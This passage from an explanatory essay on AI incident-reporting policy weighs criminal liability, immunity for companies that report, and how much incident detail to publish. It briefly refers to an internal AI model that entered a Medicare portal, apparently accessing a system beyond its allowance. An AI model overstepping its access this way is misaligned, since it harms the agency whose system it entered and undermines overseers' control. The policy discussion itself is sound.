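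The same review recommended that departments consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm from a model it developed. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because fines are too small to matter to such wealthy firms. But a company that fears prosecution has less reason to volunteer evidence, and giving it immunity for reporting would weaken its reason to be careful. One solution would be to protect the report but still let prosecutors charge the company using evidence they found independently, as the American law does. The company should also lose this protection if it reports late, because otherwise it could wait until a journalist called.

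The government would also consider requiring rapid notice, independent evaluation and published safety frameworks, and it plans to introduce its legislation in 2027. These requirements would combine confidential reports with some publication, but the recommendation on incident reporting commits the government only to "consider" requiring reports within a set time.

### Arguments for wider publication

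In September 2026 OpenAI argued that decisions about AI should rest on "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves", and said that publishing incidents lets others investigate the same problems and test its explanations. Its first six reports only partly meet that aim. OpenAI warned that they were individual cases that did not show how often such behaviour happens or reflect the full range or severity of incidents its framework covers. To tell whether the problem was growing, outsiders would need counts of incidents and of the runs OpenAI had searched, neither of which would help an attacker much.

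*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written at the governor's request by a group led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, draws a lesson from tobacco companies, which knew more about the dangers of smoking than they told the public. The comparison is a fair warning that companies may hide unwelcome research. It is less helpful for deciding what to publish, because telling smokers about cancer didn't help anyone harm others, whereas publishing some facts about AI models would.

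In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman, Ruth Appel and colleagues call for standard reports of flaws in AI systems, legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and a way to send each report to every company it might affect. Outside researchers would then have their own test results, which a developer could not redact. But they can test only the models they have access to. The model that entered the Medicare portal was internal, so legal protection would not have let an independent researcher examine it in June.

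In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe question the use of software security as a model. They argue that publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, because the maker can issue a repair, but that nobody should assume the same of AI research. Their test is whether defenders can use the information and whether attackers would have discovered it anyway. The Medicare flaw passes easily, because the agency needed only to switch off a portal. A finding that an AI model helps people write convincing fraudulent messages is a harder case, because there is no single system to repair and there are millions of possible victims. Banks and telephone companies could still prepare if they knew of the finding, and they would not need to see the messages.
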